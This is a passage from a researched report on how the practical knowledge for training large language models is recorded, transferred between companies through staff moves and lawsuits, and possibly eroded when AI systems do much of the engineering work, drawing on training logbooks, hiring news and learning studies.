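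The staff therefore restarted from points where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs would shrink. An outsider could apply this rule from the text alone. But the rule rests on a correlation, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the divergences. They also list changes that worked badly, such as a switch to a simpler training algorithm, which they reversed after progress stalled.

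Elsewhere they give decisions without the reasons. They left out parts of a public text collection because those parts made small test runs unstable or "were otherwise deemed unsuitable". In their table of settings, the peak learning rate falls as the models get bigger, up to the one with 66 billion weights, then rises by half for the largest. They don't explain this exception in their description of the setup. They published a curve of the learning rate they actually used, so a reader can copy every reduction, but they give no rule for how large a reduction should be.

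The team that kept the logbook may not have had much of a reason to record. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that uses the logbook as its main example, quotes a warning from it that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. The team had no time for extensive tuning and mostly followed settings that other developers had published. Google's staff had no better explanation for the roughly twenty spikes in loss that occurred while they trained PaLM. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), they recovered only by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the data. People can record every step of a remedy like this without understanding why it works.

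### The loss spikes in Marin 32B

More recent accounts include more explanation. Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments while they are still running, scaled up a recipe from a model with 8 billion weights to one with 32 billion. The larger model had many more loss spikes, or sudden jumps in error. When the team posted the loss chart, some people replied that the run was doomed and others hedged. The team recalls that "some trusted people" said privately that it was probably fine. In the team's experience, spikes did little harm if the model recovered quickly, as this one did at first.

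The team still tried to prevent the spikes. Gradients (calculations of how to change the weights to reduce the error) were often large just before a spike, so after 56,400 steps the team lowered the cap on their size from 1.0 to 0.2, but this didn't work. Unusually large changes to the weights always came before the large gradients, so after 72,200 steps the team capped these changes too. Luca Soldaini, a researcher outside the project, suggested skipping the worst steps, as the developers of the open OLMo models did. The spikes may have become milder, but they continued. The team also accidentally switched off the cap on weight changes for a few thousand steps. By step 80,000 the model was having spikes that neither cap could prevent.

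The team then tried twice to save the run without changing the model's design. It rebuilt the training algorithm's records of past changes, which helped for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. It also tried a different algorithm, Muon, but the loss eventually began to rise. Since neither fix lasted, the team concluded that the problem was in the model's attention mechanism.

Attention determines how much each word in a text affects the way the model processes the others. For each word, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of words. If the queries and keys grow too large, so do the scores, which can make training unstable. QK-Norm rescales both lists to a standard size before the multiplication. The team added QK-Norm and resumed training from the weights saved at step 80,000. The spikes disappeared.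 The loss was higher at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), less than half a per cent of what the model had already processed.

Other developers, including the OLMo team and Google DeepMind, had already reported that QK-Norm helped, and Marin's staff had considered it. They left it out because their smaller model and a trial run of a larger one had been stable without it, a decision they attributed to "some hubris". They had the relevant explicit knowledge but could not tell that this run would need QK-Norm. More contact with experts might not have helped, since the experts who saw the chart disagreed.

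It still isn't certain that the run needed QK-Norm. Marin points out that Meta's Llama 3 team seems to have trained much larger models without it, so better settings might have been enough. The earlier evidence from OLMo 2 was ambiguous too. Raschka, who writes about model designs, notes that its developers also moved another rescaling step when they added QK-Norm, which makes it hard to say how much QK-Norm contributed.

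Marin's later mistakes were easier to explain. In the final stage of training, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The team found some of the test's questions in the training data, in an old copy that had stayed on the cluster after someone corrected the original. This would normally raise a score, but the model had apparently learned the questions in one format and did badly when the testing software used another.

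The team also found a fault in how it shuffled its data. The software chose the example at position x by calculating (ax + b) mod N, where N is the number of examples and a and N have no common factor. This uses every example exactly once, but if a is small, neighbouring examples come one after another. The team suspected the shuffle when the training loss moved to a new level while the loss on separate test text stayed the same. It adopted a shuffle that mixes the positions more thoroughly, replaced the mathematics data, and repeated the final stage. The discarded attempt had used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth as many as went into the finished model.

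### A hidden bug in SmolLM3

Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, had a problem that, unlike Marin's spikes, caused no obvious failure. It was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens. After 1 trillion, the model was still improving but was not as good as the team expected. Dobson says in *What training a world-class LLM looks like* that the team caught this only because it was comparing the model's progress so carefully.

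The cause was in the code for tensor parallelism, which splits the model's large tables of weights between several processors. Each processor fills its part with random starting values, which it generates from a number called a seed. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that every processor had the same seed, so their random values were not independent. The team only had to add each processor's number to the seed to fix this, but because the model had started from the wrong values, they also had to restart the run from the beginning.

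A team that had trained no earlier models might not have known what to expect after a trillion tokens, and could have finished training without discovering the bug. Hugging Face had trained several, so its staff knew what to expect. That knowledge depended on somebody having trained models before, but it was not necessarily tacit, because the staff could have written it down as a table of scores.

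Meta's team had also wasted some early runs on a bug in its tensor parallelism code, and an account of it was public from 2022. Hugging Face still made a mistake in the same kind of code three years later. A warning in a 114-page logbook helps only if a reader remembers it at the right moment, which an automated test doesn't require. The course notes on OPT-175B recommend small tests like this before every expensive run.

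### What a reader can do from the text

A competent engineer who has read these accounts could add QK-Norm from the start, watch the size of the weight changes for early signs of a spike, give each processor its own seed, shuffle the data properly, and search the training data for test questions. None of this requires meeting the people who made the mistakes. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) now teaches such lessons in a course on training large models. One slide includes the advice to decide how to pack documents together before starting, because the choice affects the loss.

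Teams can also now calculate some of what they used to judge from experience in full-scale runs. In 2026 Marin published a forecast for a model with 129 billion weights, of which it uses 16 billion at a time. The team predicted a final loss of 2.252 before the run began, and the actual loss was lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). A good forecast gives staff a standard to check the run against, which Hugging Face's team had to get from experience, but staff still have to work out what to do if the run falls short.

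Readers can learn a lesson from a log more easily than they can learn when it applies. Marin's index, *Selected Experiment Reports*, gives a conclusion for each experiment, including that a certain safeguard "seems not harmful. We'll use it." Another team can copy that choice and follow the links to the data. But Marin's experience with QK-Norm suggests that results from one size of model can mislead people about another size, even the people who got the results.

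### Teams that worked from public recipes

Several teams have completed large runs with mostly public methods. *LLM-jp* (2024), from Japan, reports training a model with 13 billion weights in 26 days. It says that teams basically have to handle loss spikes by trial and error, but that "fortunately" this run met none that could not be resolved. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which cites Meta's logbook, describes training a model with 7 billion weights for 49 days on a brand new cluster. Hardware caused most of the interruptions, because the team had already dealt with the software bugs in preliminary tests.

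Finishing a training run is easier than producing a model that compares well with others. OPT-175B, SmolLM3 and Marin 32B all completed training and compared well with other models, at least those their developers chose for comparison.

| Model | Team's earlier experience | Scale of the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Meta had trained smaller models of the same type | 992 processors, two months | Roughly equal to GPT-3 on 10 tasks, worse on 3 |
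| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face had trained several models, including two earlier versions | 11 trillion tokens | Better than Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of similar size |
| Marin 32B | An 8-billion-weight model and a larger trial run | 6.4 trillion tokens | Average score of 65.2, against 63.2 for OLMo 2 and 68.1 for Qwen 2.5 |

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports the results for SmolLM3 and says that the company used public datasets and training software. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), Marin's team was mostly busy with other projects while it worked on its model.

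Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now do the main training of a model like Llama 3. Dozens of contributors had spent a year on the company's first large model, BLOOM. If the estimate is right, much of the skill those contributors needed is now in recipes and software that anyone can download. But Hugging Face presumably means people who already know how to train a model, and every team in the table had trained at least one before.

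There is less evidence on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a program scores the model's attempts at tasks. DeepSeek used it to produce R1, a model released in January 2025 that reasons at length before answering. Hugging Face then started Open-R1, but set out to reproduce R1's distillation pipeline, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's answers. Distillation lets a team copy much of what reinforcement learning achieved without getting reinforcement learning to work themselves.

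Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* comes closer to testing whether others can repeat the method. The company reports that one researcher with a single server used an open recipe, based mainly on SmolLM3's, to reproduce the main later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, within weeks. This suggests that the basic procedure is easy to pass on, though Pluralis is describing its own success, and a small run avoids many of the problems that made OPT-175B difficult to train.

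### Starting again outside Google

Yi Tay's move from Google to a start-up gives a better idea of what experience adds to a recipe. He was a co-lead of Google's PaLM 2 model, according to Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, and left to co-found Reka. He described the change in March 2024 in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup*.

Many of the practical skills Tay had used at Google were no help at Reka. He had always worked with Google's own processors and software, and found the standard tools for other processors "alien". Some of the clusters Reka rented failed every few hours, and others had such slow storage that saving a checkpoint could time out. Reka had to build its own tools for monitoring and storage. At Google, someone had once accidentally left a training job running for a month, and it produced a finished model without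 failing. Tay suspects that a dedicated hardware team there had protected him from problems he never knew about.

Tay's sense of which settings would work was more useful. A large company can test its choices on a series of increasingly large models, but Reka could afford only a few short trials. It had to change many things at once and rely on what Tay calls "Yolo", gut feeling and instinct. He says Reka matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in less than a year, and that a strong prior sense of what works is probably one of the easiest explanations.

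As a founder, Tay has an incentive to say this, and he admits that the gambles "fortunately turned out well". Start-ups whose gambles failed are less likely to write about them. Some of what he calls instinct may also have been explicit knowledge, such as the settings of a model that had worked. Still, his account helps explain the successes at Marin and elsewhere. Experience reduces the number of trials a team needs, but a team without it may reach the same result if it can pay for more trials.

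### How much the followers borrowed

Open developers have followed the leading companies quickly, which is therefore good evidence that a competent team can recover most of what it needs. It is weaker evidence that the text of a recipe is enough, because these teams also borrowed working designs. Hugging Face recommends starting from a design that already works, and notes that Qwen's first models started from Llama's design and Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's. A team that does this benefits from thousands of earlier experiments without knowing what most of them were.

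Published recipes also rely on other models' outputs. About 30 per cent of Marin's main training data was labelled "synth", for synthetic, meaning that another model had written or rewritten it. If those models disappeared along with the people who built them, a team with the same recipe would have to find or make different data.

The companies' silence makes failures just as hard to interpret. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, Marin 32B scored 15.3 and Qwen 2.5 scored 36.3. A much smaller Nvidia model scored 68.3, which Marin's team attributes to the Nvidia model's training data. The team doesn't know what data Qwen used. If data explains the gap between Marin and Qwen, Marin mostly lacked a list of sources and proportions, which Qwen's developers could write down but have chosen not to publish. A developer repeating its own work would have that list if it had kept its records.

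Records would not replace practice, however. Hugging Face considers training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that does so every year. It names Qwen and DeepSeek as examples, although both also had talented staff and a lot of computing power. If practice matters this much, the people who make the decisions during a run learn things that people who only read about it do not.

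## What researchers carry when they change AI companies

Engineers who leave an AI company are allowed to take what they have learned but not the company's files. Their results at the next company are some evidence of how much memory and skill can achieve without records, as the British team's results were after Los Alamos. This evidence is rarely clean, because a newcomer also gets different colleagues and code and often much more computing power. In two recent lawsuits, the old employer also claimed that people who left had taken files.

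### What insiders say is scarce

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (Dow Jones, 2025) reported that a handful of top researchers had built up "tribal knowledge" that was almost impossible to replicate. Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* dates the article to 27 June and gives its original title, which begins *It's Known as 'The List'*.

The phrase "tribal knowledge" comes from one researcher, whom the reporters don't name. "Almost impossible to replicate" is outside the quotation marks, so it may be the reporters' own wording, and they give no example of a task that only these people could do. They do mention that researchers from rival companies had lived in the same houses in San Francisco and discussed papers there. Such knowledge spreads through personal contact, as the laser builders' did, but it also crosses between companies,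 so no single company could lose it by closing a project.

Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that fewer than 1,000 people in the world were qualified to build the most advanced language models. That is still far more than the fifty to seventy good weapon designers that the American laboratories had in the late 1980s. According to a commentary in Mint, such people know how particular models behave, which evaluation methods work, and which design choices survived many failed experiments. People could write much of this down, as Marin does when it publishes its failed experiments.

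Companies don't usually spend fortunes on knowledge they could get for nothing, so high pay suggests that researchers' experience saves time, but it doesn't show whether others could acquire the same experience. The Journal described packages of $100 million for a select few, and reported that Meta planned to invest around $70 billion in AI that year and wanted about 50 people for its new team. If all 50 had received $100 million, which they did not, the total would have been $5 billion, or about 7 per cent of the year's investment. With so much money going into computing, a researcher who prevents a few failed training runs or saves some months may be worth the price.

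Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers worry they will lose their bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work of developing new models.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's experience with training large models evidently did not guarantee a good result. It had trained OPT-175B, published the logbook, and developed the Llama models, whose design other companies borrowed. But in April 2025 its new model, Llama 4, "fell flat", as the Journal put it, and some of Meta's researchers removed the project from their LinkedIn profiles. Reuters' *Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines launches an open-weight AI model* (2026) also calls the release disappointing.

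Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by hiring. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data (Fortune, 2025). The deal brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to lead a new "superintelligence" team. Paoli (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has a literal list of AI all-stars*, reported on 1 July that Zuckerberg had revealed the first 11 members. One recruit told the Journal that the aim was a "transfusion from the country's top AI labs".

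Accounts of the pay differ. The Journal reported $100 million packages, while eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* describes signing bonuses of up to that amount. Such bonuses would be much more generous than the packages if the packages were spread over several years. Lucas Beyer and two colleagues, who had left Google in 2024 to open OpenAI's Zurich office, moved together to Meta, and Beyer denied that they had received $100 million. Zuckerberg failed to recruit some of the people he most wanted, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer.

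Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, in April 2026, about nine months after the first 11 names became known. Yi Tay and his colleagues at Reka moved at a similar pace, matching some leading models in less than a year.

The independent results available for Muse Spark are too narrow to show how much Meta had improved. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis compared a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, with other models on building interactive 3D scenes. *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports ratings of 1033 for Muse Spark, 1021 for a model from the much smaller Thinking Machines Lab, and 966 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. So by then Meta had a competitive model on at least one task, but the comparison doesn't include Llama 4 or the version of Muse Spark that Meta released in April.

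Even a large improvement would not have shown what the recruits brought with them, because Meta changed several other things at about the same time:

- It was investing heavily in computing, which allows a team to run more trials and larger models.
- Its stake in Scale AI gave it a close connection to a supplier of training data.
- It reorganised the work under a new leader who reported directly to Zuckerberg. If Llama 4 had suffered from bad decisions more than missing skill, this alone might have helped.
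- Everyone in the field had another year of published methods and open models to learn from.

Meta also stopped publishing its main models' weights, according to Reuters, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for the cause. Meta changed many things besides its staff, which was sensible if it wanted a better model. But to isolate the value of the recruits' knowledge, researchers would need a company that hired a similar group and changed little else.

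Axios reported that several of the recruits also left Meta quickly, some of them for OpenAI. Anything they had taught their colleagues by then would have stayed at Meta.

### Thinking Machines before and after its losses

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. It raised about $2 billion that July, but some of its founders still left. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, describe the departures up to January 2026, when three members of the founding team returned to OpenAI together. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason. Limited computing power and unclear product plans may have contributed.

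| Date | Departures | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | | Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models |
| Late 2025 | Andrew Tulloch, to Meta | |
| January 2026 | Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, to OpenAI, followed by at least two other researchers | |
| July 2026 | Lilian Weng, reportedly to OpenAI | Inkling, its first model trained from scratch |
| November 2026 | | Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini |

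Axios counts Weng as the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Dagens PS' *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare*, a Swedish report citing Business Insider, says three of six co-founders and 13 of the 42 original staff have left. The co-founder counts probably differ over who was officially a co-founder.

The company delivered much more after the January departures than before them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced a model with 975 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion at a time. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reported that it scored 41 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the highest of any American model with public weights but below the best Chinese ones. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reported that Inkling Small scored 40 with less than a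 third as many weights.

Progress continued after Weng left. In November Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Small 31 points on a revised index, on which the original Inkling Small scores 13. Scores from the older version aren't comparable. The successor is about twice as large and produces about four times as much text per task, so better methods may account for only part of the gain. The other new model, Inkling 2 Mini, has a more unusual design. It passes each token through half of its layers three times, which saves on weights, and it matches a Chinese model that uses about five times as many weights at a time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026).

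A team can lose several of its founders and still train a good model. But the before-and-after comparison understates how much the founders mattered. A company less than a year old would not have released many models anyway, and the people who left in January may have settled parts of Inkling's design before they went. By July the company had also grown to about 200 employees, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*, and in March it had agreed to a large computing deal with Nvidia. It also used a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, to generate some of the early data for the later stages of training.

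More important, most of the original staff stayed. If 13 of 42 left, 29 remained who could explain earlier decisions to newcomers, and they still had the code and records. This fits Collins's view that collective knowledge lasts as long as the group does. Nobody outside the company knows whether Inkling would have been better, or come out months earlier, if everyone had stayed.

### Skill, secrets and the law

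Trade secret law protects particular confidential information, such as source code or an unreleased design, but not the general skill engineers acquire on the job, even though their employer paid for the practice. Tacit knowledge is hard to assign to either category. An engineer who has seen a hundred failed experiments can't forget them on joining a rival, and may not be able to say which of them influenced a later decision.

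Courts in many places let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar enough job. California, where many leading AI companies are based, rejects this argument. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that California courts think the argument would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for competitors after leaving, which the state does not permit. An employer there has to show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

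Where the law permits it, as in Britain, an employer can put departing staff on garden leave, keeping them on full pay for some months while they do no work and may not start elsewhere. They still have their knowledge, but it has time to go out of date, and the old team has a chance to move ahead. A researcher in California can usually resign and start at a rival straight away, so the rival gets that knowledge while it is still current.

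An employer suing a rival over trade secrets has to show more than copying by departing staff, as Elon Musk's company xAI found. Eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and xAI accused two of them of copying source code and other confidential material. It sued OpenAI in September. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in February 2026, noting that "allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were absent. She dismissed xAI's revised complaint on 15 June. *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* (Moreno, 2026) explains that xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* adds that xAI cannot file the same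 suit again.

The case ended before anyone had to establish whether the engineers took something useful, so it doesn't show whether xAI's code was worth more to OpenAI than the experience of the people who wrote it. A later article in Mondaq argues that xAI would have struggled anyway to prove that anything taken was used, because even a model's developers cannot trace one of its abilities to a particular file or method.

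The article suggests looking at speed instead, and gives the example of a dispute over self-driving cars. WeRide's former chief executive had started a competitor, AllRide, which demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed this independently in that time, and in 2019 the court accepted that as enough for a preliminary injunction. The expert was in effect estimating that experienced people need more than ten weeks to rebuild something like this from memory. However, WeRide had hired the expert, and the court's decision was only provisional.

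Shared mistakes can be better evidence of copying than fast progress. In a case about design software, a competitor's program contained the same bugs and oddities as the original. Engineers who rebuild a program using only their skill will make different mistakes. Fast progress is weaker evidence in AI than in self-driving cars because teams with no access to a leader's files can often catch up quickly, as the open projects have shown.

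### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over the development of consumer hardware. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple alleges that some of them took confidential files and that OpenAI used job interviews to extract information. OpenAI denies this and accuses Apple of treating ordinary interviews as theft.

In October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple interview guides, scripts and technical presentations, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). For now, he refused to give Apple early access to OpenAI's hardware research or to what the former employees had made there. Those records would be the most useful for separating skill from copied documents.

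At a hearing on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reported. At the end of November, OpenAI countersued and Apple asked to expand its complaint to at least 481 secrets, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. As of 1 December, the court had not ruled on whether anyone had stolen trade secrets.

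Apple's complaint is mostly about documents, although Mint's commentary treats the case as an example of people carrying undocumented judgment to a new employer. If Apple is right, experienced engineers who knew the products well still thought files were worth taking. That would fit the experience of the British scientists, who missed the numerical results they had left in America. It would be weaker evidence about training models, since hardware depends on exact dimensions, suppliers and test methods that few people could memorise.

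### Star analysts who moved alone or together

AI companies do not publish figures on how well researchers perform after a move, but better data exist for another highly paid profession, the stock analysts who study companies and advise investors. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, studied 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. An analyst's job seems easy to move, since analysts can follow the same companies from another bank.

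The performance of stars who changed employers fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years. CBS News reports that 46 per cent did poorly in the year they moved, so slightly more than half did not. The size and length of the decline depended on how they moved, according to *Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper from the same research:

| Type of move | Change in performance |
|---|---|
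| To a bank with weaker capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| Alone | Among the largest declines |
| To a bank with similar capabilities | A decline lasting two years |
| To a bank with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
| With colleagues from the old team | No significant decline |

These categories overlap, since an analyst could move alone to a stronger bank. Still, luck before the move doesn't easily explain the pattern, because a lucky analyst's performance should fall whether they move alone or with colleagues. The pattern fits better with the idea that part of a star's skill was in working with particular people and using a particular bank's resources.

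The study doesn't prove that moving with colleagues caused the better results, because the analysts were not assigned to groups at random. A bank that hires a whole team may also give it more money and freedom. People who move in groups may already have had the strongest working relationships. Investing in new hires also didn't always benefit the bank. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria found that the group a star joined worked less well afterwards.

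Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, attributes most of the effect to the employer and the networks that people build inside it. The important exception was women who were stars, who often continued to do well after moving. He thinks they had relied less on internal networks, which men often dominated, and had chosen their new employers more carefully. If so, how much people can take with them varies even within one profession and depends partly on how they learned to do the job.

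AI researchers seem to act as if their colleagues matter. The Journal reported that some were negotiating with Meta as "package deals". Beyer and his two colleagues have moved together twice, from Google to OpenAI and from OpenAI to Meta. The three founders who left Thinking Machines together were returning to a larger company where they had all worked before. If they resemble Groysberg's analysts, they should have lost little. A researcher who joined Meta alone, soon after Llama 4, would have risked losing more.

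Even three close colleagues are a small part of the group that trains a frontier model. They may know how to choose an experiment together, but they still have to learn whom to ask about the new company's data, processors and tests, and whose answers to trust. Weapon designers needed the same kind of transactional knowledge to deal with the factories. This knowledge is about people who stay behind when a researcher leaves.

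## What engineers learn when AI does the work

Researchers who change companies take with them skills they gained by doing the work. During an accelerated run, staff would instead set goals, read reports and decide what the AI systems should try next. If the systems then disappeared, the staff could repeat the work only if they had learned enough by supervising it or had kept the necessary skills from before the run. Researchers have studied how people learn and lose skills when AI helps them, but mostly on tasks much smaller than training a frontier model.

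### How much people still do themselves

Leading developers already leave most of their programming to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that staff added to its main codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool, Claude Code, had not written any for eight months, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

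AI took over less of the research, and did so later. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

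OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures time, reporting that by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify successful tasks and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

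These are the companies' own measures, and OpenAI calls its efforts preliminary. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offers a partial outside check. It worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia*. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, though with a lot of uncertainty. It also concluded that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful from the published version, so readers cannot check much of this. If METR is right, the company is not yet in an accelerated run, and its staff still get more practice than they would in one.

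Engineers who work with AI get practice mostly in deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Within Anthropic, setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 to 22 per cent of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. This keeps people busy, as agents spend around 80 per cent of a session waiting for a person, according to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. One engineer complained of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

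A fault at Anthropic illustrates what engineers might fail to learn under this division of labour. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic says the job would normally have taken two or three days. An engineer who reads Claude's answer learns about the flag, but probably misses a lot about the rest of the cluster that they would have learned by spending those days searching.

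Staff may also learn less from one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Fewer people now post in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where those questions have moved. An Anthropic employee recalled that asking a colleague for help with a script used to create "a little mutual awareness". The laser builders learned through this kind of contact. A researcher who asks an agent may get a better answer sooner, but the colleague who used to answer no longer hears what is going wrong.

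### Learning a new library with and without AI

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested the effect on learning directly in a randomised trial at Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each participant had to write two features using Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could produce correct code for both, and the others worked without it. Everyone knew that a quiz would follow, and nobody could use AI on it.

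The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if AI had no effect. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant saved them.

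People who worked without AI made more errors and had to resolve them. Shen and Tamkin think this is partly why that group learned more. The same explanation would apply to the crashed training jobs, since the engineer there got the solution without working through the errors.

The average hides large differences between people who used the assistant in different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns:

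| How participants used the assistant | Average quiz score |
|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | Below 40% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the writing | Below 40% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | Below 40% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 65% or more |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% or more |

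People who asked the assistant only about concepts were the second fastest group, behind those who had it write everything. They hit many errors and fixed them on their own. At least in this trial, people could use AI and still learn about as much as those who worked without it, without necessarily taking longer.

But Shen and Tamkin randomised access to the assistant, not how people used it. Programmers who ask about concepts may be more curious or more able, and might have scored well anyway. Some of the six groups had only two or three members. So the table is a reason to try the better habits, but weak evidence that a manager could get the same scores by requiring them.

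A larger trial did randomise the kind of help. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or a tutor that offered teachers' hints and withheld the answer. In practice sessions, students with the chatbot did 48 per cent better than those without AI, and students with the tutor did 127 per cent better. In the exam that followed, which nobody could use AI for, the chatbot group did 17 per cent worse than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about the same as that group. The design of the tool can therefore prevent most of the harm, but even the tutor group's gains in practice did not carry over to the exam. A developer that judged its staff by their results during a run with AI help could similarly overestimate their skill.

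Both trials measured what people knew soon after a short period of work on material new to them. Staff on an accelerated run would already know the field and would work with the systems for months. In that time they might learn things that can't be learned in an hour, or they might grow more used to handing the work over. The Anthropic trial also used a chat assistant, not an agent that writes and runs the code by itself. Shen and Tamkin expect an agent to have a stronger effect on learning because it leaves people with even less to do, but they did not test one.

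### Losing a skill one already had

The programmers who scored badly on Trio had never known the library, so they had not lost any skill with it. But many senior researchers at an AI company trained models before agents could help, and they risk getting worse at it.

The best-known evidence for this kind of loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI after it was introduced with those from the three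 months before.

Before they started working with AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After a few months of using AI on some days, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had the skill to begin with.

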